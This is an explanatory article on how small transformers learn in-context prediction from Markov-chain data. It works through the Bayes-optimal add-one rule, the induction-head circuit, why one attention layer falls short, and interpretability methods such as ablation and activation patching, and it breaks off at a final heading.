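# How transformers learn to use their context: evidence from toy data sources

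## Transformers, context and artificial data sources

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and produces a probability for each token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. The tokens the model has received so far are its context.

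Training sets the numbers inside the network, called its weights. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model still adapts its predictions to the input sequence, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a language model that receives a few lines in a made-up notation will often continue in that notation, although the notation never appeared in its training data. It is hard to learn from ordinary text how a fixed network does this, because nobody knows the correct probabilities for the next word of a novel or an email. Many researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial sources, which generate sequences by a rule the experimenter has chosen. If the rule is simple enough, the experimenter can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the model's output with it.

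### From tokens to a prediction

Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the tokens so far and $\hat\pi(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$ for the probability that the model gives to a particular next token. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the $N$ positions of a sequence and over many sequences:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi(s_{n+1} \mid s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

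This loss is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 0.69 nats; if it gives 1/6, the loss is 1.79 nats. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the weights in many small steps.

Inside the network, each position in the sequence has its own vector, which starts out as a learned representation of the token at that position (its embedding). The components of the network then take turns adding to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one component adds to it is available to all the components after it. A transformer consists of layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block. In the two-layer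 model that Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained, the residual stream at the end is a sum of just five terms:

$$x = \text{embedding} + \text{attention}_1 + \text{MLP}_1 + \text{attention}_2 + \text{MLP}_2$$

This additive form lets a researcher study what each component does by removing its term and measuring how the prediction changes.

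An attention block contains one or more attention heads. Each head copies a weighted mix of information from earlier positions to the current one. To do so it multiplies the vector $x_i$ at every position $i$ by three learned matrices, which yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The query at the current position and the key at an earlier position together fix how much weight that earlier position gets. The value is the information that the head copies from it. For the current position $n$:

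$$a_{ni} = \frac{\exp(q_n \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le n} \exp(q_n \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head}_n = \sum_{i \le n} a_{ni}\, v_i$$

The expression on the left is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between them. If a head has eight positions to draw on and all eight scores are equal, each position gets a weight of 1/8 and the head copies a plain average. If one score is higher than the others by 2, that position gets a weight of 0.51 and the other seven get 0.07 each. The sums stop at $n$ because language models mask out later tokens; otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would leave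 the softmax with almost no gradient for training.

The dot product of two token embeddings does not depend on the tokens' positions, so designers supply position information separately. Gibson and colleagues use a scheme that changes the score according to the distance between the two positions. A head needs some form of position information to pick out, for example, the token immediately before the current one.

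An MLP block is a small feedforward network with one hidden layer. It applies the same calculation to the vector at each position separately, so it can transform information that attention has moved to a position but cannot move information between positions. After the last layer, another learned matrix maps the residual stream to a score for each possible next token, and a softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

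### What the weights hold and what the context supplies

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer without attention or MLP blocks. It can use only the current token, so at best it can reproduce how often each token followed that one in the training data. In their example, it learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The model makes the same prediction after a given token in every document, even if a different token has repeatedly followed it earlier in the document.

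Attention also lets a transformer use information from its context. If a story has already mentioned a character with an unusual surname, an attention head can copy the name from the earlier mentions without any change to the weights. The network adapts through its activations, the intermediate vectors it computes for each new input. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) makes the same point about networks trained across many tasks, which come to adapt through their activations alone. Gibson and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of learning from slow parameter updates to a fast computation inside the network.

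Training stores the procedure for using the context in the model's weights, so a model's abilities don't divide cleanly into those stored in the weights and those taken from the context. A model may also use the context only to work out which of several memorised patterns applies. Its outputs can then look much like those of a model learning a pattern afresh, and experimenters need data whose origin they control to tell the two apart.

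### Why researchers use artificial sources

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) identify two problems with natural language in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. It has no true probability distribution to check a model's predictions against, and in large models nobody can separate calculation from recall of the training data. In one of their artificial tasks, which they compare to wind tunnels, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols with 20 symbols, one pair at a time. After five pairs, the correct probability for each of the 15 remaining symbols is 1/15. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such pairings and the training data contained $10^5$ of them, so a model that gets the probabilities right on new pairings cannot have recalled them from training.

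An artificial source also lets the experimenter change one property and keep the rest fixed. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of distinct sources in the training data from 8 to 1,024 in powers of two, making each smaller collection a subset of the larger ones. With internet text, nobody could double the number of sources while keeping everything else constant, or even say what counts as a source.

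The data sources range from regression problems, where the model receives example inputs and outputs of an unknown function, to processes with hidden states. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026), the generating process first selects a class of rules and then a rule within it, which lets the experiment test whether transformers weigh whole classes correctly. Markov chains are a useful middle ground. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) point out that regression problems, which separate inputs from outputs, are only a special case of how language models use context. A Markov chain produces a plain stream of tokens, as text does, and its next token remains uncertain even to someone who knows the process completely. Markov chains are still far simpler than English, but the formula for the best possible prediction fits on one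 line.

### Markov chains and the Dirichlet prior

In a Markov chain of order $k$ the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. For order 1 it depends on the current token alone, and a single table, the transition matrix, describes the whole process. Here is one for the three tokens A, B and C:

| Current token | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
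| C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each row adds up to one. If this chain runs for a long time, about 41% of its tokens are A, 41% are B and 18% are C, whatever token it started from. These long-run frequencies are the chain's stationary distribution. They are of little use for predicting any particular step. For example, A makes up 41% of the tokens, but the token after an A is another A only 10% of the time.

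If every training sequence came from this one matrix, the model could store nine numbers in its weights and ignore everything in the context except the current token. To make the context matter, experimenters use many matrices and do not tell the model which one produced a given sequence. They usually draw each row at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. For a row $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_V)$ over $V$ tokens its density is

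$$p(\theta) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{V} \theta_j^{\alpha_j - 1}$$

The parameters $\alpha_j$ control what typical rows look like. When they all equal 1, the exponents are zero and every possible row is equally likely, which gives the uniform Dirichlet prior. Values well below 1 favour rows in which one or two tokens have nearly all the probability, while large equal values favour rows with nearly equal probabilities.

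Edelman and colleagues mostly use two or three tokens and the uniform prior, and they draw a new matrix for every training sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that this amounts to unlimited training data, and that Edelman and colleagues do not explore how a trained model performs when the prior changes. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues instead draw a set of between 4 and 2,048 matrices over ten tokens before training, and generate every training sequence from a matrix in that set. Gibson and colleagues follow the same design. The number of distinct sources in the training data is the source diversity, $K$.

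### A worked example

Take the context

A B A C A B B A

and suppose it came from an unknown Markov chain of order 1 over the three tokens. What should a predictor expect next?

The crudest evidence is how often each token has occurred. A occurs four times, B three times and C once. These counts are the unigram statistics of the context, and a predictor that relied on them would give A the highest probability, 4/8.

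But the current token is A, and in a Markov chain the prediction depends on which tokens tend to follow A. The context contains three earlier As, followed by B, C and B respectively. Counts of how often one token follows another are called bigram statistics. As raw proportions, they give B a probability of 2/3, C 1/3 and A 0.

The zero is a problem because three observations are too few to conclude that A can never follow A, and if an A did come next, the loss would be infinite. The standard fix is to add one imaginary observation, called a pseudo-count, for every token before dividing. The counts become 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, out of 6, so the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

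This looks like a fudge, but under a uniform Dirichlet prior it is exactly the right answer. To see why, write $\theta_{AB}$ for the probability that B follows A, and so on for the other pairs. For a given matrix, the probability of the seven transitions in the context is

$$\theta_{AB}^2\, \theta_{AC} \cdot \theta_{BA}^2\, \theta_{BB} \cdot \theta_{CA}$$

The experimenter drew the three rows independently, so the factors from rows B and C carry no information about row A, and they cancel. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for row A, which is constant, by the remaining factors. After the context, then, the density of row A is proportional to $\theta_{AB}^2\, \theta_{AC}$. The probability that B comes next is the average of $\theta_{AB}$ under that density:

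$$P(\text{B next}) = \frac{\int \theta_{AB} \cdot \theta_{AB}^2\, \theta_{AC}\, d\theta}{\int \theta_{AB}^2\, \theta_{AC}\, d\theta}$$

Both integrals are over all rows that add up to one. For whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, a standard formula gives the integral of $\theta_{AA}^a\, \theta_{AB}^b\, \theta_{AC}^c$ as $a!\, b!\, c! / (a+b+c+2)!$. The numerator is therefore $3!\,1!/6! = 1/120$, the denominator is $2!\,1!/5! = 1/60$, and the ratio is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A.

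Nothing here depends on having three tokens. Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of times token $j$ followed token $i$ in the context, and let $N_i$ be the total number of transitions out of $i$. In the ratio of integrals nearly all the factorials cancel, and what is left is the add-one formula:

$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + V}$$

The add-one rule is much older than neural networks. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, traces it to Laplace, who derived it for two outcomes with what would now be called a Bayesian argument. For other Dirichlet priors, $\alpha_j$ replaces the 1 in the numerator and the sum of all the $\alpha_j$ replaces $V$. The choice of prior can matter a lot in a short context. With every $\alpha_j$ at 0.1, the probability that A follows A in the example falls to 0.03, and with every $\alpha_j$ at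 10 it rises to 0.30.

The derivation assumes that the first token reveals nothing about the matrix. In their published experiments, Edelman and colleagues draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, so it carries a little information about the matrix and the formula is very slightly off. They note that the difference becomes negligible as the context grows.

### Measuring the distance from the best prediction

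"Best" here has an exact meaning. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the one with the lowest expected loss, given how the experimenter draws sources and what the context shows. To compare other predictors with it, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$:

$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The KL divergence $\text{KL}(p, q)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. If the next token has distribution $p$ and a model predicts $q$, the model's expected loss is $\text{KL}(p, q)$ plus the entropy of $p$, which is the uncertainty that remains whatever the model predicts.

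It follows that the Bayesian prediction is optimal. Across all the times a particular context turns up, whichever source produced it, the distribution of the next token is the average of the sources' predictions, with each source weighted by its probability given the context. Only a model that outputs this average has a KL term of zero. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the general argument: a system that minimises log loss on sequences from randomly drawn sources is driven towards the Bayesian mixture of those sources, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it. *Variational Prediction* (2023) credits Aitchison with proving in 1975 that the same mixture also has the lowest average KL divergence from the true source's distribution.

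Now suppose the example context came from the transition matrix in the table above, so the true probabilities after A are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3.

| Prediction after A B A C A B B A | A | B | C | KL from the true row (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| Unigram proportions | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0.38 |
| Raw bigram proportions | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | infinite |
| Bigram counts plus one | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.03 |

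These figures are for one matrix and one short context, and a different matrix could change their order. Unigram counts do worse than equal probabilities here because this chain seldom repeats an A. Averaged over many chains and long contexts, they do better than equal probabilities, so they are a plausible intermediate solution for a model in training. Bigram counts do better still. Gibson and colleagues show that in long contexts the loss of bigram counts is never above that of unigram counts, and that the two are equal only when the next token does not depend on the current one. Counting longer patterns does not reduce the loss further, because in a chain of order 1 the next token depends on no token before the current one.

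The KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and papers order them differently. With the true distribution first, as in the table, the divergence is infinite if a prediction gives zero probability to a token that can occur. Park and colleagues put the model's prediction first. In that direction the raw bigram proportions score only 0.11, and wrongly ruling out a token barely affects the value. Gibson and colleagues put the Bayes-optimal prediction first and the model's second. KL values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

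The argument for optimality establishes which predictor is the target of training, but not whether a transformer learns it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) names two conditions for this. Some setting of the weights must represent the optimal predictor, and training must find that setting. There is good evidence that both conditions hold for Markov chains. Several groups whose work *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reviews found that transformers develop an induction head, a circuit that estimates transition probabilities from the context.

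### Inferring a source or recalling one

A model using the inference strategy predicts from the statistics of the context alone, as the add-one formula does, and this works equally well on sources that never appeared in training. A model using the retrieval strategy identifies which training source produced the context, then predicts with the probabilities it memorised for that source.

Park and colleagues point out that both strategies are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. The prior for inference covers every matrix that the Dirichlet distribution could produce, while the prior for retrieval covers only the $K$ matrices in the training set. With so few candidates, a short context is enough to identify the right one, so retrieval gives sharper predictions on training sources. However, the weights must store all $K$ matrices, and retrieval predicts poorly when the sequence comes from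 a source outside the training set.

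## The induction head, which counts what followed the current token

To predict from bigram statistics, a model must identify which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A transformer can do this with two attention heads in successive layers. Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in small language models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and they named the second-layer head an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the name by analogy with inductive reasoning: if B followed A earlier in the context, B is more likely to follow A again. Usage has since loosened. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), for instance, applies the term to a whole transformer that completes the pattern.

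### The circuit on the running example

Take the context A B A C A B B A again, and number its positions from 1 to 8.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | B | A |
| Stored predecessor | none | A | B | A | C | A | B | B |
| Attention from position 8 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The first layer contains a previous-token head. At every position, it attends only to the position just before and adds the identity of the token there to the residual stream. Position 4 now holds both its own token, C, and the token before it, A.

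In the second layer, the query at position 8 carries the current token, A, while the key at each position carries the stored predecessor. The two match at positions 2, 4 and 6, which get equal scores and so equal attention. The head copies the tokens at those positions, B, C and B, and their average is 2/3 B and 1/3 C, the raw bigram proportions.

The induction head attends to the tokens that came after earlier As, not to the As themselves. In what Elhage and colleagues call the central trick, each key describes the previous token, so a search for A finds the token that followed it. They call it K-composition when a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output. In the two-layer language model they analyzed, K-composition was the only significant interaction between the layers, and it linked a single first-layer head to several second-layer heads.

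The search also includes the current position. If the context ends in A A, the last position has A as its stored predecessor, so it matches. This match is correct because the final A is an observation of what follows A.

### A set of weights that does this

Edelman and colleagues prove by writing down the weights that two attention layers with one head each are enough. They give each position a vector with three blocks, each with one entry per possible token. With three possible tokens, the vector has nine entries. The first block records the current token, with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 elsewhere. The other two blocks start empty and will later hold the previous token and the output, respectively.

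In the first layer the query matrix is zero, so the current token has no influence on the scores. A separate vector for each distance takes its place. It consists of ones for a distance of one step and zeros for every other distance. The remaining matrices, written for row vectors with $I$ as the identity matrix, are

$$W_K^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} cI \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

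The preceding position gets a score proportional to $c$ and all others get 0. As $c$ grows, the softmax moves all the attention to the preceding position. The value matrix takes the token from the first block there and writes it into the second block here. After this layer, position 4 in the example holds

$$(0,0,1 \mid 1,0,0 \mid 0,0,0)$$

which stands for "C, preceded by A". The second layer needs no position information. Its weights are

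$$W_Q^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} cI \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query reads the current token and the key reads the stored predecessor. Their dot product is $c$ if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The value matrix copies the token at each matching position into the third block, so position 8 ends up with $(1,0,0 \mid 0,1,0 \mid 0,\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$, and the output matrix reads off the last three entries. A moderate $c$ is enough. If matching positions score 5 higher than the others after scaling, the three matches in the example together receive about 99% of the attention.

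The first position has no predecessor, and under these weights it can only attend to itself, so it records its own token as the previous one. In the example, this adds a false match at position 1, and the output becomes 1/4 A, 1/2 B and 1/4 C. A special marker at the start of the sequence, like the one in Elhage and colleagues' models, removes the problem. Even without the marker, one false match has little effect in a long context.

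A transformer's last step is a softmax, which is meant to take something like logarithms of probabilities, but this circuit supplies the probabilities themselves. Applying the softmax directly to the proportions 0, 2/3 and 1/3 gives 0.23, 0.45 and 0.32, which is much too flat. Doubling them first gives 0.15, 0.56 and 0.29. Edelman and colleagues note that a linear adjustment of this kind can get close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice.

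Other constructions divide the work between the two layers in the same way. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) had already described a two-layer circuit in which the previous-token head re-encodes the token it copies. Without labelled blocks, the re-encoding lets the network tell "A is here" from "A was just before". Wang, E and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Transformers Get Rich* that one head per layer can approximate the induction head with an error that does not grow with context length. Their proof also uses only positions in the first layer and only content in the second.

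### Why one attention layer is not enough

Positions 6 and 7 of the example both hold a B, but only the one at position 6 should count, because it followed an A. In a one-layer transformer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence. A head can learn to favour Bs or recent positions, but no key contains information about whether a B came after an A. The head could attend to the earlier As instead, but their values contain no information about what followed them.

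One-layer language models use cruder rules. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in these models copy earlier tokens to places where the training data make them plausible. The heads cannot handle combinations of three tokens flexibly, so they make characteristic errors. For example, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay".

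Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, give a formal version of the limitation. Suppose a one-layer transformer has $h$ heads, vectors with $m$ entries and $p$ bits of precision per number, and that it gives the right answer on every sequence of length $n$ over three symbols. Then

$$h \cdot m \cdot p = \Omega(n)$$

so the product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and entries will do, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$.

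The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ between 1 and $k$. Alice may send Bob one message, after which he must name her $i$-th bit. She does not know $i$, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now they build a sequence together. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob fills the odd positions with zeros, except for a question mark just before bit $i$, and adds another question mark at the end. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, the sequence is

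0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token that followed the earlier question mark is the bit Bob wants, so a transformer that solves the induction task will output it. In a one-layer transformer, each of Alice's tokens adds a term to the softmax sums, and she can compute these terms without knowing $i$ because the query always comes from the same final question mark. She adds them up and sends Bob the totals, about $m$ numbers per head. Her message is therefore roughly $hmp$ bits long, and it cannot be shorter than $k$ bits.

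This argument fails for a transformer with two layers. By the second layer, each bit's position also holds the preceding token, so Alice's keys depend on where Bob put his question mark and she cannot add anything up in advance.

Sanford and colleagues define the task as copying what followed the most recent match. Their proof also covers a head that averages over all matches, since the final question mark has only one earlier match. But the bound is weak for small models on short sequences. In the detailed version of the proof, Alice sends $3p$ bits for each of $m+1$ numbers per head. For a model with one head, 16 entries and 32-bit numbers, that is 1,632 bits, but a sequence of 101 tokens contains only 50 of her bits. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a one-layer model of that size could solve the task at that length.

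Edelman and colleagues trained one-layer models on their Markov chains, with and without MLP blocks and with two kinds of position encoding. Even after eight times as much training, the models did not predict noticeably better than unigram statistics. Any solution that the theorem permits at this size would presumably have to pack much of the context into a few very precise numbers.

Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation about keys by changing the architecture of language models so that each key became a learned blend of the keys for the current and preceding tokens. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked. An induction head normally needs a second layer only because an earlier component has to put information about the preceding token into the key.

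### Copying one match or averaging over all of them

Elhage and colleagues describe the induction head, which finds an earlier example of the current token, looks at the token after it and copies that token. This works well on text that repeats itself. They fed their model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row, and the induction heads still attended to the right places, although ordinary statistics about which words follow which were no help. Olsson and colleagues later defined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability.

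In a Markov chain, a single earlier match is weak evidence. In an explanatory post about their paper, Edelman and colleagues give this sequence from a chain over three tokens:

1 0 1 1 2 0 2 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 2

The current token is 2. It has occurred twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1. A head that copies from the most recent match predicts 1, while a head that averages gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The chain produced 0 next.

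The cost of copying is easy to calculate for the transition matrix used earlier, where A leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Each earlier A provides one independent draw from that row. A copied token is therefore correct with probability $0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.46$, whereas always guessing B would be correct 60% of the time. An average over many matches gets steadily closer to the whole row, and log loss rewards exactly that. Edelman and colleagues call a head that averages in this way a statistical induction head. If $e(s_i)$ is the vector for the token at position $i$, and $N$ is the number of positions whose predecessor equals the current token $s_n$, the head's output is

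$$\text{head}_n = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \,:\, s_{i-1} = s_n} e(s_i)$$

The same two-layer circuit can either average over all earlier matches or copy from the latest one. If the second layer scores matches on content alone, every match gets the same weight and the head averages. If it also favors recent positions strongly enough, the latest match gets nearly all the attention and the head copies. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging describes even the original language-model heads more accurately. In Elhage and colleagues' example, a passage about the Dursleys, the head picks up every earlier "D", which definitions based on the most recent match don't account for.

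A drawback of dividing by $N$ is that three matches produce the same output as three hundred in the same proportions, whereas the add-one rule would give different outputs.

### What the trained models learned

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training reaches them, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with one head per layer on fresh random chains over two or three tokens. The models were tiny, with 16 entries in each position's vector, and each sequence was 100 tokens long. They measured the KL divergence between the model's prediction at the last token and the true row of the transition matrix.

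All the models relied on unigram statistics for a long stretch of training before coming close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. Ten runs with different random starting weights and data followed the same course, though the final improvement came at different times. By the end, the models' predictions were much closer to the bigram rule's than to the unigram rule's.

The attention patterns fit the construction. At the start of training, attention was spread evenly over the context. By the end, each token in the first layer attended to the one before it. In the second layer, when the current token was a 2, the final position attended to all the tokens that came immediately after a 2.

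Another experiment in the post suggests that the circuit also works on kinds of chains it wasn't trained on. Edelman and colleagues trained a model only on chains over four tokens in which every token is equally common in the long run. The model still predicted quite well on chains drawn from the full range, and its attention had the same induction pattern.

These results are better evidence that the model counts than that it uses any exact formula. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a context of 100, the current token has typically occurred about 33 times. The add-one rule then differs from the raw proportions by less than 0.06 for any token, so a model that did not use the prior would still score well at the last position.

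Attention patterns show where a head collects information but not whether the prediction depends on it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests this dependence on a related artificial task by removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's attention and values as they were. Accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%, so the first-layer heads in that model mattered almost entirely through the information they passed to the second layer.

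## How a behaviour is traced to particular heads and layers

Researchers test whether a prediction depends on a head by changing the head's output and measuring how the prediction changes. These interventions are slow and their results are easy to misread, so most studies start with faster measurements that don't alter the model.

### Comparing outputs with candidate predictors

The easiest measurement uses only the model's outputs. The researcher lists several rules the model might have learned and measures how far the model's predictions are from each rule's. Gibson and colleagues used four rules. Two infer their predictions from the context, one using unigram counts and the other bigram counts. The other two retrieve what was learned in training by averaging the $K$ training matrices, where each matrix $T^{(k)}$ has a weight $w_k$ proportional to the probability that it would have produced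 the context.

$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, T^{(k)}_{ij}$$

One of these two works out $w_k$ from how often each token occurs, the other from the transitions.

A model that infers and a model that retrieves can make nearly the same predictions on training sources. Gibson and colleagues therefore averaged the KL divergence over two equally weighted sets of sequences, one produced by training matrices and the other by newly drawn matrices.

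A close match between a model's predictions and a rule's predictions identifies the rule but not the circuit that implements it. Gibson and colleagues got bigram-count predictions even from a stripped-down network that cannot form an induction head. The candidate rules can also be hard to tell apart. With many training sources, both of the rules that use only unigram counts give all tokens roughly equal probabilities, so some models were close to both.

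### Scoring where a head attends

The next measurement uses the attention weights. Let $a_{ni}$ be the weight that position $n$ gives to position $i$. Gibson and colleagues' induction score is

$$\phi_{\text{ind}} = \left\langle \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\sum_{i=2}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_{i-1} = s_n]\; a_{ni} \right\rangle$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the token before position $i$ equals the current token and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is therefore the share of attention that goes to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The angle brackets stand for an average over many sequences.

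On the context A B A C A B B A, a perfect induction head scores only 5/8, because the first position doesn't count and the first B and the C have no earlier occurrence to match. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 0.20. In a sequence of 256 tokens over a vocabulary of ten, the perfect head would score close to 1 and the evenly spread one a little over 0.1, so a small positive score is no evidence of an induction head. Gibson and colleagues set their threshold at 0.45.

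They also recorded the average weight on the preceding token, which is 1 for a perfect previous-token head. A third measure, $e^H$, where $H$ is the average entropy of the attention weights at the last position, effectively counts the positions in use. It equals 3 when three positions share the weight equally, and 256 when attention is even over 256 tokens.

For language models, Olsson and colleagues scored heads on each of the two parts of their definition of an induction head. They repeated 25 random tokens four times and measured how much each head attended to the tokens that induction would pick out. They scored copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1, by whether the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to (the final softmax turns logits into probabilities). The copying score is needed because, in models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attend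 to the right places but have a negative copying score, and an attention score alone would have counted these as induction heads.

### Splitting the logits into direct contributions

The last step before the softmax is a matrix multiplication, so each logit is a sum with one term per component. If $u_t$ is the output matrix's vector for token $t$, the two-layer model's logit for that token is

$$z_t = u_t \cdot \text{embedding} + u_t \cdot \text{attention}_1 + u_t \cdot \text{MLP}_1 + u_t \cdot \text{attention}_2 + u_t \cdot \text{MLP}_2$$

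Most transformers normalise the residual stream (rescale it to a standard size) before each component uses it, so the sum is exact only if the researcher holds the rescaling factor fixed.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Suppose the five terms add 0, 0.2, 0.1, 1.5 and 0.2 to the logit of B minus the logit of A. The total is 2, which makes B about 7.4 times as probable as A. Three quarters of that total comes directly from the second attention block. A researcher can also split a head's term by the earlier positions it copied from, to see which tokens raised B's logit relative to A's.

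In a model without MLP blocks, these terms account for nearly all of the output. Olsson and colleagues point out that the embedding term depends only on the current token, so all in-context learning in such a model must come from the attention heads.

The method misses any effect that a component has through later components, which includes nearly all of a previous-token head's effect. Olsson and colleagues also describe a head in a 40-layer model that attends to the matching word in another language but doesn't always raise that word's logit. They guess that later layers need to process its output first.

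### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the change in the output or the loss. Another vector has to replace the one removed, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

| Ablation | What replaces the output | What the change measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Everything the component adds | Later layers may never have met such an input in training |
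| Mean | Its average over many inputs | The part that varies with the input | The average may not occur on any real input |
| Resample | Its output on another input | The difference between the two inputs | The result depends on the other input |

If a head adds 3 to the same logit in every context, zero ablation shows an effect, but mean and resample ablation show none. These two are more useful for studying in-context learning, since a constant carries no information about the context. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer resampling. They cite the argument that it gives each component only values that the component would have on some input.

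Ablating a head also changes where later heads attend, if they use its output in their queries or keys. Olsson and colleagues exclude this effect with a pattern-preserving ablation. They run the model once to save every attention pattern, then run it again with the head's output set to zero and every head using its saved pattern. The later heads attend to the same places as before, but the values they copy no longer include anything from the ablated head. In an induction circuit, a full ablation of the previous-token head would break the circuit, but a pattern-preserving ablation should have little effect because that head acts mainly through the second layer's keys.

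A stricter test replaces a head's attention with the exact pattern that a hypothesis predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did this in two-layer, attention-only models and reported the results in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Ablating a head increases the loss, and he measured how much of that increase the idealised pattern recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. About a quarter of the induction head's effect therefore remained unexplained, although its attention pattern fitted the simple description of an induction head.

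### Patching an activation or a single connection

Activation patching with a chosen second input is the resample ablation from the table, with the input chosen to answer a specific question. In one task from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the model has to finish a sentence. For example, Mary and John go to a store, the text stops after "John gave an apple to", and the next word should be "Mary". The researcher runs the model on a second sentence with a different answer, records one head's output, and inserts it into the run on the first sentence. If the logit of "Mary" falls and the logit of the other answer rises, the head's output carried information about who should receive the apple.

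The second sentence largely determines what the experiment can find. Mueller and colleagues note that if it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name. A head that only detects that a name comes next would have much the same output in both runs, so patching it would have almost no effect.

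Patching can support a stronger conclusion than ablation. If the output gets worse after an ablation, the component may have carried the relevant information, or the ablation may have disrupted later layers. Disruption is an unlikely explanation when a patch moves the model from one definite answer to another. Gibson and colleagues took the second attention block's output on a sequence from one training chain and patched it into the model's run on a sequence from another. The model then predicted from the first chain's transition matrix.

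Patching a head changes the input to every later component at once. Path patching instead changes the vector along one route and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this lets researchers study how components affect one another.

### Tracing a two-layer model one edge at a time

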